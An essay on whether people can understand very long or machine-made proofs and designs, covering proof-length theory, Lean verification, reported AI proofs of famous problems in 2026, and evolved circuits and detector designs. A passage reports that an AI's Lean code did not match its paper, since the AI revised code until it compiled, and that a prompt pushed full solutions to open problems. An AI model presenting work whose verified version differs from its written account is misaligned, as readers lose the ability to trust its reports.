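Let *S* be the statement "*S* has no proof in arithmetic with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols." If *S* had such a proof, arithmetic would prove something false, and a finite check would expose the contradiction. So if arithmetic is consistent, *S* is true. Arithmetic can also prove *S*, by checking that no string with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols is a proof of it. But because *S* is true, every proof of it in arithmetic has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If we add the axiom "arithmetic is consistent," we can prove *S* in about a paragraph, as we just did.

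*S* is an artificial example. In 1987, the logician George Boolos published a more natural one, an inference about a fast-growing function. It has a short proof in second-order logic, where statements can refer to all properties as well as all objects. Boolos showed that a proof in first-order logic, where statements can't refer to all properties, would need more symbols than the universe could hold.

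The theorem gives slight reason to hope that people could understand a superintelligence's proofs. A proof may be too long to follow because of the system it is written in, and a new axiom or concept could shorten it enough to read. People would still need a reason to accept the axiom.

No single system can make every proof short, though. Suppose we could calculate a limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof from the length of its statement. A computer could then decide whether a given statement was provable by trying every proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can do this for systems that include arithmetic. So any such system has theorems that are short to state but whose shortest proofs are extremely long. We can't tell from logic alone whether people would care about any of these theorems.

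### Proofs that nobody can read

In 1976, mathematicians had to decide what to do about unreadable proofs. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, announced a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They supposed that some maps need five colours, and considered the smallest possible map of this kind. They showed that it would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 patterns of countries. For each pattern, a computer checked that any map containing it and needing five colours could be made smaller and still need five, which contradicts the assumption that the map was the smallest. The checks took more than a thousand hours of computer time.

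The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this was not a proof in the traditional sense. He thought a proof must be *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and confirm it. Nobody could do that here, so mathematicians who accepted the theorem relied partly on an experiment with a machine.

Tymoczko imagined Martians who have a mathematical genius called Simon. Once Simon's arguments become too long for the others, they start to accept theorems because "Simon says" so. Tymoczko thought that appeals to a computer had much the same form, except that people have good evidence that computers are reliable. A superintelligence that announced theorems without proofs would be in Simon's position.

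Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied that surveyability affects whether we can check a proof, not whether it is a proof. This seems right, and it fits the difference between *checking* a result and *following* it. Long proofs written by humans also raise this problem. The classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra, runs to more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred authors, and very few people have probably read all of it.

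Software has since resolved most of the worry about checking the proof. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, at Microsoft Research, completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem, in which a small trusted program confirms every step, including the correctness of the big computation. Readers can now be more certain that four colours are enough, and they can follow the strategy, which can be described in a paragraph. But a large part of the explanation for why no map needs a fifth colour is still a list of cases.

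A much longer proof appeared in 2016. The mathematician Ronald Graham had asked whether we can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no *Pythagorean triple* is all one colour. A Pythagorean triple is a set like 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825.

The colouring that works for the numbers up to 7,824 is easy to check, because it has been published. Proving that none works up to 7,825 meant ruling out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, or about 10²³⁵⁵. Symmetries and heuristics reduced this to about a trillion cases, which 800 processors worked through in two days. The proof took up 200 terabytes. Someone reading 25 characters a second without a break would need about 250,000 years to read it. A separate program checked the proof, so the result is about as certain as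 computation can make it, but nobody has explained why colouring becomes impossible at 7,825 and not at some other number.

### Long so far, or long for ever?

A proof can be long because nobody has simplified it yet. In 1868 Paul Gordan showed, by heavy calculation, that an infinite family of algebraic expressions could all be built from a finite list. Mathematicians spent the next twenty years trying to extend his calculations to harder cases. In 1888 David Hilbert proved a far more general result in a few pages, with an argument that didn't calculate the list. The proof of the four-colour theorem has shrunk less. By 1997 Neil Robertson and three colleagues had reduced its list of patterns to 633, which is still far too many for most readers to check.

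Other proofs have to be long, at least in a given system. If eleven pigeons go into ten holes, some hole must contain at least two pigeons. This is obvious to people because they can count. But programs like the one that solved Graham's problem rely heavily on a rule of inference called *resolution*, which combines two conditions into a new one. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the number of resolution steps needed to prove the fact about pigeons grows exponentially with the number of holes. A reader who saw only the resolution proof for a hundred holes might conclude that the fact had no short explanation.

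The 200-terabyte proof could be like that. There may be a page of mathematics, in terms nobody has thought of, that explains why colourings of this kind must fail, or there may be no reason beyond the cases themselves. Readers of the long proofs that AI systems wrote in 2026 face the same uncertainty.

Finding one short proof is enough to show that a result has one, but it is hard to show that a result has none, because someone has to rule out every candidate. With an alphabet of fifty symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of a thousand symbols. If P equalled NP and someone found a fast enough algorithm, a computer could search for short proofs efficiently, but hardly anyone expects this.

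The same difficulty affects Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose a program could calculate *K*(*x*) for every string *x*. Then we could use it to write a short program that goes through the strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity above a million bits. That short program would describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. So no program can calculate *K* for every string. Gregory Chaitin used similar reasoning to show that each consistent formal system has some limit *L* such that it cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity greater than *L*, even though all but finitely many strings do.

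A superintelligence would face these obstacles too. If it searched at length for a simpler account of one of its inventions and failed, that would be some evidence that none exists, and better evidence than a human failure. But unless it could supply a proof, as Haken did for the pigeonhole principle, nobody could be sure that the next attempt would fail.

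## How much of the mathematics AI produced in 2026 do people understand?

Between September and November 2026, AI systems produced proofs of several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Mathematicians are now almost certain that many of these results are true, but they can follow only a few of the proofs. Most of their certainty comes from Lean, a proof-checking language that can confirm a proof is correct even if nobody has read it.

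### What Lean checks

A mathematician using Lean writes a theorem and its proof as a program. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a textbook might write only 2*j* + 2*k* = 2(*j* + *k*). In Lean, the author must also define "even" and supply the rule behind each step, such as the rule for taking out a common factor. Helper programs can find many of these rules automatically. A small program called the kernel then checks each step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow.

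The kernel might contain a bug, so programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Unlike an AI model, the kernel applies fixed rules literally, as Hindustan Times explains. An AI can try thousands of flawed arguments without harm, as long as Lean rejects them.

Translating a long proof into Lean used to be slow, tedious work. AI systems became good at it in the summer of 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026). In early September, Anthropic announced that its agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. By November they could do it in 30 hours. A start-up called Axiom Math translated the classification of the finite simple groups and reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

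If Lean accepts a file, the code proves the statement written in it. Someone still has to check that the statement is the intended one. Suppose a file is meant to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but its author has mistakenly defined "prime" as any whole number above 1. Lean would accept the proof, but the theorem would be trivial, because every even number above 2 is 2 plus a whole number above 1.

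Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, suggests four questions to ask about any proof that an AI writes in Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises them:

1. Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean by the theorem?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

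These questions don't cover a written proof that comes with the code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a user who showed OpenAI's chatbot a true theorem with a wrong proof. The theorem was that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 it equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. The user asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, and it returned a correct proof based on the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Someone who heard only that the Lean version compiled might still have believed the wrong proof.

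### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Engineers use them every day, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for the answer.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a flow can blow up. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), which is equivalent to one agent working continuously for about a hundred years. The agents wrote around 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to produce a 166-page paper.

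OpenAI's proof includes an outside force that pushes the fluid, which the official problem permits. This lets a mathematician work backwards by writing down a flow that blows up after one second, putting it into the equations, and calculating the force that would produce it. Every flow corresponds to some force, but the force usually becomes infinite too, and the problem requires a smooth one. The flow therefore needs violent motions whose effects on the equations almost cancel, leaving only a gentle remainder for the force to supply.

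The mathematician must then prove that the same force, acting on the same fluid, cannot produce another flow that stays smooth. OpenAI's paper does this by taking two solutions and showing that their difference is zero.

People had already explored this strategy. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had been constructing forced blow-ups for several years, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were building on their work. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, told NPR that everyone had expected this Millennium problem to be the next to be solved.

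Even so, the first readers learned little. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Buckmaster called it terribly written, though he said his own hurried, AI-assisted papers were not very well written either. All three were criticizing the exposition, and none of them said that people couldn't understand the ideas.

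Few mathematicians doubted the result, because OpenAI had also published a Lean proof that compiled. But a month later, Bastounis and colleagues showed that the Lean proof does not match the paper.

One of their examples is a step that solves an equation by adding up waves. Each wave has a pair of whole numbers as its frequency, and the number of waves with frequency about *k* grows in proportion to *k*. In the paper, the bound on each wave shrinks like 1/*k*³, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/*k*², which is finite. This bound requires controlling four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The Lean code uses a bound that shrinks like 1/*k*⁴, which requires five more, so it proves a slightly weaker result than the paper claims. The difference probably doesn't affect the main theorem, because the input is smooth and so has derivatives of every order.

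In the other example, a bound on the effect of pressure, the code reaches a different formula by a different argument.

Such mismatches arise because the AI keeps revising its Lean code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that procedure compares the code with the paper. If the paper contains a mistake, the AI also has a reason to look for another proof. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That result covers all possible texts, so careful readers can still compare a particular paper with its Lean code.

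They do not say the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, Lean had checked one proof while people were trying to read another.

On 26 October, seven weeks after the announcement, the mathematician Scott Armstrong reported that specialists had largely grasped the idea. He thought people could understand it but would not have come up with it themselves.

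"Largely" leaves some room for doubt, and grasping the idea of a proof is easier than checking 166 pages of estimates. Still, in less than two months, specialists went from learning almost nothing from the paper to making sense of it. The proof changed little, if at all, in that time, and the readers did the work that Gómez-Serrano had wanted the authors to do.

### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer went through the company's repository in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI claimed to have solved 63% of the 372 problems completely and special cases of another 27%. Its model had tried about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI claimed some success with roughly one in eleven. The average result took three hours of computing, far less than the Navier–Stokes proof.

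The model mostly worked from a single prompt. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a line telling the model to present a full solution even if the problem was "open".

By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues regard repairs as normal in research mathematics. About 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, but none of the three withdrawn papers did. *The Economist*, quoted in The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), gives a lower count, with code for only 127 papers, about a third of 372. The gap may come partly from whether people count papers or problems.

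In mid-November, Buzzard noted that many of the Lean proofs had not yet undergone the tests for his last two questions.

Some of the papers depend on each other. One, which is 62 pages long, answers a version of Hilbert's tenth problem that asks whether any algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other new results from the same release, so a reader who wants to follow the whole argument has to read all three papers. Nobody had confirmed those two results when Leech and colleagues wrote.

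Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, called his blog post about the release "The Mathocalypse". He thought it was surely one of the biggest days in mathematical history, and he had no patience with people who would dismiss the papers as "AI slop". The physicist Matt Strassler, in a post collected in Planet Musings (2026), described most of the papers as "long, technical and extremely difficult to read" and said they seemed pretty useless. He accepts that they may be correct, but complains that there are too few experts to check and condense them all, and that tens of thousands more might soon arrive every month.

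A group called the Association for Human Mathematics went further and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It called the release a demonstration of power, not scholarship, according to TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?*

Aaronson and Strassler could both be right, because a paper can be a great achievement and still teach its readers almost nothing, at least until somebody works through it. One group of readers did work through a paper, and their experience shows what that involves.

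The paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is about long lists of equations like "*x*₁ − *x*₂ leaves remainder 3 when divided by 101". If some choice of numbers satisfies every equation, it is easy to find, because once you pick a value for one unknown, the equations give you the others one after another. If the best choice satisfies only 99% of them, this method may soon use an equation which that choice doesn't satisfy, and every value after that is wrong. The conjecture is that in this case, for large enough divisors, finding a choice that satisfies even 1% of the equations is NP-hard, which would mean that no polynomial-time method can always do it unless P equals NP.

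Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. After the release, she spent nearly all her time for several weeks studying OpenAI's proof with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and other colleagues. She also had help from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's public model. By the end of October she had given two talks on the proof.

She describes the main innovation as a new code (a systematic way of adding redundancy to data) and calls it "Hadamard with a noise test". She also picked out smaller tricks that might be useful elsewhere, including a quadratic expression that behaves like a linear one. Within a month, she had turned a paper that was hard for mathematicians to read into a two-hour talk for specialists.

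Few of the other papers will get that much attention. If four experts spent three and a half weeks on each of the 372 problems, the work would take about a hundred person-years. This is a crude estimate, since many of the problems are less important and some of the proofs must be easier. But the model needed about 1,100 hours of computing to produce the results, and could start on another batch the next day.

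### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. About 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes are below any number *x*. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis that implies the estimate is about as accurate as it could be, with an error of at most roughly √*x*.

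One of OpenAI's October papers proved a weaker limit of about *x*^(7/8). For *x* = 10¹⁶, ignoring smaller factors, this limit allows an error of 10¹⁴, compared with 10⁸ under the Riemann hypothesis.

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the full hypothesis. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no ordinary paper. According to Torres, Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

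The Lean and Mathlib communities spent the next day checking it. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems.) Their report, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answers all four of Buzzard's questions:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib before Alpöge's proof existed.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
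- Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it was exactly what Alpöge's code proved.
- Lean's own kernel and several other checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs, which assume only set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

The communities have "full confidence" in the proof. Their certificate covers the original hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a more general version.

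Nobody claims to understand it, including Alpöge. He chose the approach, starting from a simpler problem that he did understand, and he says that Claude then "far outpaced" him. The argument passes through a chain of transformations, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. A sum over the first *X* numbers uses about √*X* transformations, so a sum over the first million uses about a thousand. In a footnote quoted by Hindustan Times (2026), Alpöge says that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

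This disappointed many mathematicians, who had little doubt that the hypothesis was true. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that computers had already confirmed it for trillions of cases. "We really wanted to know why it was true," Maynard said. In March the mathematician Terence Tao had told an interviewer that people prize such problems partly because a solution should require a new kind of mathematics or a new link between distant areas. Understanding AI reports that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains either.

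Brian Conrad of Stanford University said it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin." He used an image from the mathematician Daniel Litt, of a library that holds every possible book. Calegari said Alpöge had found the volume with the proof and taken it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the usual way.

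I think Calegari has the better argument. Conrad is right that the release leaves most of the explaining to other people, and that mathematicians used to expect the author to do it. But Alpöge might have needed years to understand the proof on his own, and many people can now study it at once. He has also promised to write it up properly. Conrad's objection would be much stronger if Alpöge had pretended to understand the proof, or if nobody had been able to check the code.

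On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted an attempt to settle the hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral adviser, had been reading the unfinished 940-page draft for months and called it credible and free of major gaps, according to the New York Times report excerpted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft.

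Masullo may be able to fix these. For now, mathematicians can be sure that one of the proofs is correct, but they can't follow it. An expert could follow the other, but nobody can be sure it is correct. Traditionally, a reader checked a proof by following it, so checking it also meant understanding it. Calegari wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

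### Proof digestion

Tao ranked three results from 20 November by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a human-readable proof that solutions to the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can blow up. Next was a 79-page paper that claims a Navier–Stokes blow-up with no outside force. It was also readable, but incomplete because it relied on a numerical certificate that Alpöge and Buckmaster, who wrote the paper, had not yet released. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

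Digesting a proof means working out which steps matter, connecting them with ideas people already know, and rewriting the argument until others can learn and use it. Moshkovitz did this for the Unique Games Conjecture. A Lean certificate makes this work safer, because readers know the code contains a correct argument, but they still have to digest it themselves.

Programmers have a similar problem when they inherit somebody else's code. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) draws on his doctoral research from the 1980s into how programmers understand unfamiliar programs. He also wrote software that looked for familiar patterns in a program and replaced each with a short reference to a library. The rewritten program did the same thing as the original, but he hoped it would be easier to understand. He suggests doing the same with proofs, by searching for a shorter equivalent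 of the one the AI found.

If a proof repeats the same 40-line argument a thousand times, those passages take up 40,000 lines. Naming the argument, stating it once and citing it in one line each time reduces them to 1,040 lines, or to 1,000 if the argument is already in the library.

Letovsky accepts that size may not be the only thing that makes a proof comprehensible, and shortening something can make it harder to understand. For example, programmers often shrink the code of a web page by changing every name to a single letter, which makes it almost impossible to read. A short proof helps people only if its pieces mean something to them. Finding the shortest proof is also difficult. A computer could in principle check every text shorter than the proof it already has, but there would usually be far too many to try.

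His idea does suggest that 17 million lines is a poor measure of how hard the Riemann proof is to understand. Translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 13 million lines, though specialists had understood that proof for decades. Alpöge's code depends directly only on Mathlib, so it must build everything the proof needs that Mathlib lacks. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Much of the code may therefore spell out mathematics that somebody already knows.

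Alpöge also says that the code "is full of garbage" and that he should have cleaned it up before posting. In his original announcement, quoted by thezvi, he predicted that the argument would be "massively simplified, likely immediately". Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. Both could be right if people quickly remove the garbage and then take years to distill the ideas that remain.

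The economist Campante argues in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less* that proofs nobody understands should increase the demand for people who can explain them. He compares this with an experiment in which a German newspaper's readers tried to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Afterwards they trusted the news less, including that newspaper, but visited its website more. Mathematics may not work the same way, since newspapers sell subscriptions and hardly anybody pays for an explanation of a theorem. Universities would have to create the demand by rewarding mathematicians as much for explaining proofs as for finding them.

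### Opaque to whom, and for how long?

In all three cases, even specialists found the proofs opaque at first. In two of them, specialists who worked hard at a proof could follow its main ideas within two months. This is good evidence that these proofs were opaque because they were long and badly written. If the Navier–Stokes argument had been beyond human minds, seven weeks of reading would not have helped.

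These were favourable cases. Experts had spent years on both problems and were close to solving one of them, so they already had most of the background. The AI systems had also learned their mathematics from human books and papers, so it is not very surprising that they build proofs from human inventions such as codes, waves and derivatives. A system that had developed mathematics on its own for the equivalent of several centuries might use concepts that no human had met, and its readers would have much more to learn.

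The Riemann proof is a harder test, and it is too early to know the result. Specialists may reduce it to a few hundred pages with a clear central idea. They may instead find, after years of work, that part of it resembles the proof of the four-colour theorem, with a strategy that people can follow and a huge calculation that they can only check. At the start of December they had had the code for less than two weeks, so their failure to understand it is almost no evidence about what people can understand.

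A shortage of readers may limit what people understand sooner than the capacity of human minds does. Late in November OpenAI claimed to have found the exact limit on how efficiently computers can multiply matrices, and both OpenAI and Anthropic claimed to have settled VP versus VNP, an old question about the difficulty of algebraic calculations. *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*, a Romanian report on Aaronson's reaction, says the research community can barely keep up. Mathematicians can't start reading OpenAI's 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory because the company has not released it. If proofs keep arriving faster than specialists can study them, nobody will understand most of them, including many that a good lecturer could have explained in an afternoon.

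## Would a self-replicating probe be explainable?

samuelshadrach thought people could understand a von Neumann probe if someone taught them, and David Manheim replied that a superintelligence's version might look like a random set of actions. Nobody has built such a probe, so there is no direct evidence. But people have sketched designs for one, and computers have already designed circuits and scientific instruments that baffled the engineers who asked for them.

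### What the probe must do

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-reproduction in the late 1940s. A machine that contains a complete plan of itself seems to need a plan that includes the plan, and so on without end. He avoided this by using the plan in two different ways. His machine consists of:

1. a constructor, which builds whatever a set of instructions describes;
2. a copier, which duplicates any instructions without interpreting them;
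3. a controller, which runs the constructor, then the copier, and puts the duplicate into the new machine;
4. instructions for building the constructor, the copier and the controller.

The instructions don't have to describe themselves, because the copier takes care of them.

In 1980 a NASA summer study applied the idea to a factory on the Moon. A seed of about 100 tons would land, mine the soil, extract useful elements, make parts and assemble a second factory within a year or so. The study group thought early versions could supply 90 to 96% of their own needs. The rest, such as computer chips and ball bearings, would come from Earth, whereas a probe orbiting another star would have to make them itself.

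*Eternity in Six Hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) considers a much smaller replicator, of about 30 grams. It calculates that a civilisation that had turned Mercury into solar collectors could send such probes to millions of galaxies, using about six hours of the Sun's output. The physics is well known, but the paper does not say how to build a 30-gram factory. It assumes that people will eventually be able to do whatever nature does, and automate whatever people do.

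| Task | What people already know | What might be new |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Rocket physics, the energy of collisions | Engines, shielding materials |
| Mine | Chemistry of rocks and ores | Faster ways to separate elements |
| Manufacture | Machine tools, chip-making | Very small factories, unfamiliar materials |
| Copy instructions | Von Neumann's scheme, digital copying | Probably little |
| Correct errors | Error-correcting codes | Probably little |

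Error correction is the easiest of these to explain. Suppose the instructions are a trillion bits long and each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of changing in each generation. A probe with one set of instructions would pass on about a thousand errors. If it carries three sets and takes a majority vote on each bit, an error gets through only when two sets are wrong in the same place. That happens about three times in a million generations if the errors are independent.

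The principles behind the probe's travel are simple, but the engineering is difficult. At half the speed of light, a dust grain weighing a millionth of a gram would hit the probe with the energy of about three kilograms of TNT. Stopping from that speed would take 242 grams of fuel for every gram brought to rest, if the exhaust leaves the engine at a tenth of the speed of light. Any competent physicist can follow these calculations, but a shield that survives the dust might depend on a material that nobody has studied.

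Engineers can do a lot with such a material before anyone can explain it. Physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors in 1986 and still don't agree on why they work, but engineers have measured their behaviour well enough to build powerful magnets.

### A circuit with disconnected parts

In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex asked a computer to design a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*). The circuit had to output a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. It could use 100 cells of a reconfigurable chip, but no clock. Each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, so the circuit had to tell apart cycles that last about 100,000 times as long.

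A string of 1,800 bits set what the cells did and how they connected, so there were about 10⁵⁴² possible circuits. The program started with fifty random strings, tried each one on the real chip for five seconds, and bred the next fifty mainly from the better ones, with a few random changes. After 5,000 generations and two to three weeks, it had a circuit whose output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

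Thompson then froze cells to find out which mattered. Only 32 did, and a few of those had no wired path to the output. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. He thought a human designer would need significantly more silicon for the same job, though he admitted that a genius might prove him wrong. The circuit worked perfectly only within the 10 °C temperature range in which it had evolved.

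Thompson and a colleague later analysed the circuit in more detail and found it even odder. One tone arrives as pulses lasting 500 microseconds and the other as pulses lasting 50. They could find no activity in the circuit during a pulse, apart from a brief settling at the start. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end, the output correctly reflected how long the pulse had lasted.

They explained most of this. After each pulse, one part of the circuit oscillates in a way that depends on the pulse's length, and two other parts convert the oscillation into a steady output. The disconnected cells lie on or beside the path of signals whose timing is critical. But the researchers never found out what makes the oscillation start differently after a long pulse. Their best guess was that charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere in the chip. They could not reproduce the effect in a simulation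 or in a copy built from separate components.

Their partial explanation was still useful because it showed something that five-second tests could not. Every pulse resets the circuit to the same logical state, so the circuit is very unlikely to start misbehaving after months of normal operation.

Similarly, Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell often could not work out how their evolved oscillators worked, even when the designs followed the rules. One design broke the rules by acting as a radio, picking up a signal from nearby computers instead of producing its own.

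### Radio chips

Thompson's circuit relied on a physical effect that nobody had included in a model. A design can also baffle engineers who know all the relevant physics, as with some radio-frequency chips that a Princeton-led team described in December 2024.

These chips contain flat metal structures that carry signals between transistors. Engineers usually make them from familiar shapes, such as coils and straight lines. Emir Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and their colleagues instead divided the area into small squares, each either metal or empty. Even a 20-by-20 grid allows about 10¹²⁰ patterns. Calculating how one pattern affects signals is slow, so the team trained a neural network to predict the result and used it to search for patterns with the behaviour they wanted.

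This cut the design time from weeks to minutes. The team had some of the chips made, including an amplifier that covers an unusually wide range of frequencies, and they worked. The metal on the chips looks like a random blot. Sengupta said that people can't really understand these structures, but that human designers still have to correct some of the program's mistakes.

An engineer can simulate the blot and watch where the currents flow. But there may be no good answer to what a particular square is for, because its effect depends on many of the others.

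### Gravitational-wave detectors

Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time. The American observatory LIGO detects them by sending laser light down two four-kilometre arms at right angles and measuring tiny differences between their lengths. In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a computer to search for better layouts of lasers and mirrors. Ten mirrors or beam splitters can be arranged in more than 100 million layouts, each with its own reflectivities and distances to adjust.

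The program Urania simulated a large grid of mirrors and beam splitters. Making a mirror completely transparent amounts to removing it, so Urania could change the layout gradually by adjusting a few hundred numbers, instead of trying layouts one by one. The search used about 1.5 million processor-hours.

The team compared the results with Voyager, a proposed upgrade to LIGO, after tuning Voyager's settings for each purpose. At least 50 designs beat it. The best designs had peak improvements in sensitivity of 2.2 to 5.3 times. The best one for studying the aftermath of neutron-star collisions was 4.1 times as sensitive on average. The volume of space a detector covers grows with the cube of its sensitivity, so this design might detect nearly 70 times as many events. *Generative Optical Design*, a web page from Rana Adhikari's Caltech Experimental Gravity group, puts the increase in events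 at about 50 times.

Nobody has built any of these detectors, and the simulations leave out some sources of noise. When the researchers measured sensitivity at too few frequencies, the program produced designs that worked very well at those frequencies but not at others. Some of the simplified designs also had far too much thermal noise until the team adjusted them.

Adhikari told Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that people could not understand the first designs. The researchers made them more readable by setting each mirror to fully transparent or fully reflective and keeping the change if performance barely dropped. Understanding the designs still took months. One design sends the light through an extra three-kilometre loop before it reaches the detector. Adhikari's team realised that the loop probably applies a method for reducing quantum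 noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

Krenn and colleagues also explained a design for observing supernovae, in which light pushes on 10-gram mirrors and their movement amplifies the signal about a thousandfold. They tested the explanation by giving the simulated mirrors infinite mass, so that light could not move them. The amplification disappeared, which is good evidence that they could follow the design. For the neutron-star detector, they chose a layout simple enough to explain, even though it had half the sensitivity.

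The researchers explained three designs in detail, but Nanowerk (2025) reports that many of the machine's tricks were still completely alien to them. Even the broadband design, which they studied closely, may not have a settled explanation, because Caltech Experimental Gravity credits its improvement to a different mechanism than the 2023 paper does. Both explanations could be right if they describe different effects or different versions of the design.

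The search is also getting faster. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) replaced much of the slow simulation with neural networks, which should produce more designs for people to interpret. Klimesch and Krenn argue in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* that physicists will need new tools to understand these designs.

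One way to avoid the problem is to restrict the search. In *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks*, Lanchares, Mornas and colleagues (2026) used machine learning to choose the length, direction and internal settings of detectors that all keep the usual L shape. Physicists already know how an L-shaped detector works, so they only need to find out why these settings suit it. But this kind of search could not have found the three-kilometre loop.

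Machine designs can be simpler than human ones. Earlier software from Krenn's group designed an experiment to entangle particles that had never met, so that they share a single quantum state. The design was so unfamiliar that Krenn was convinced it was wrong. His team then worked out that it used an idea from another part of optics and was simpler than the standard method from 1993. Physicists in China built it in 2024, and it worked, according to Quanta Magazine.

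### Does a machine that copies itself need separate parts?

Thompson described how engineers keep a design manageable by dividing it into modules, which are parts with separate jobs that they can understand individually. They limit how the modules affect each other, then do the same again on a larger scale. Otherwise they would have to calculate the behaviour of every piece of metal and silicon at once. A superintelligence might be able to do that, so it would have less need of modules.

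A self-copying machine would benefit from modules for other reasons. Suppose a probe has 10,000 parts and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being faulty. If the factory can test the probe only after finishing it, about one probe in 22,000 will work. If it can test each part first, it needs to make only about ten spare parts per probe. Modules also make repair much easier, because the probe can replace a broken pump without rebuilding whatever is next to it.

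The factory also has to make every kind of part it contains. A probe with a million parts of 200 kinds needs far fewer tools than one with a million different parts, and an engineer who wants to understand it has only 200 kinds of part to learn about.

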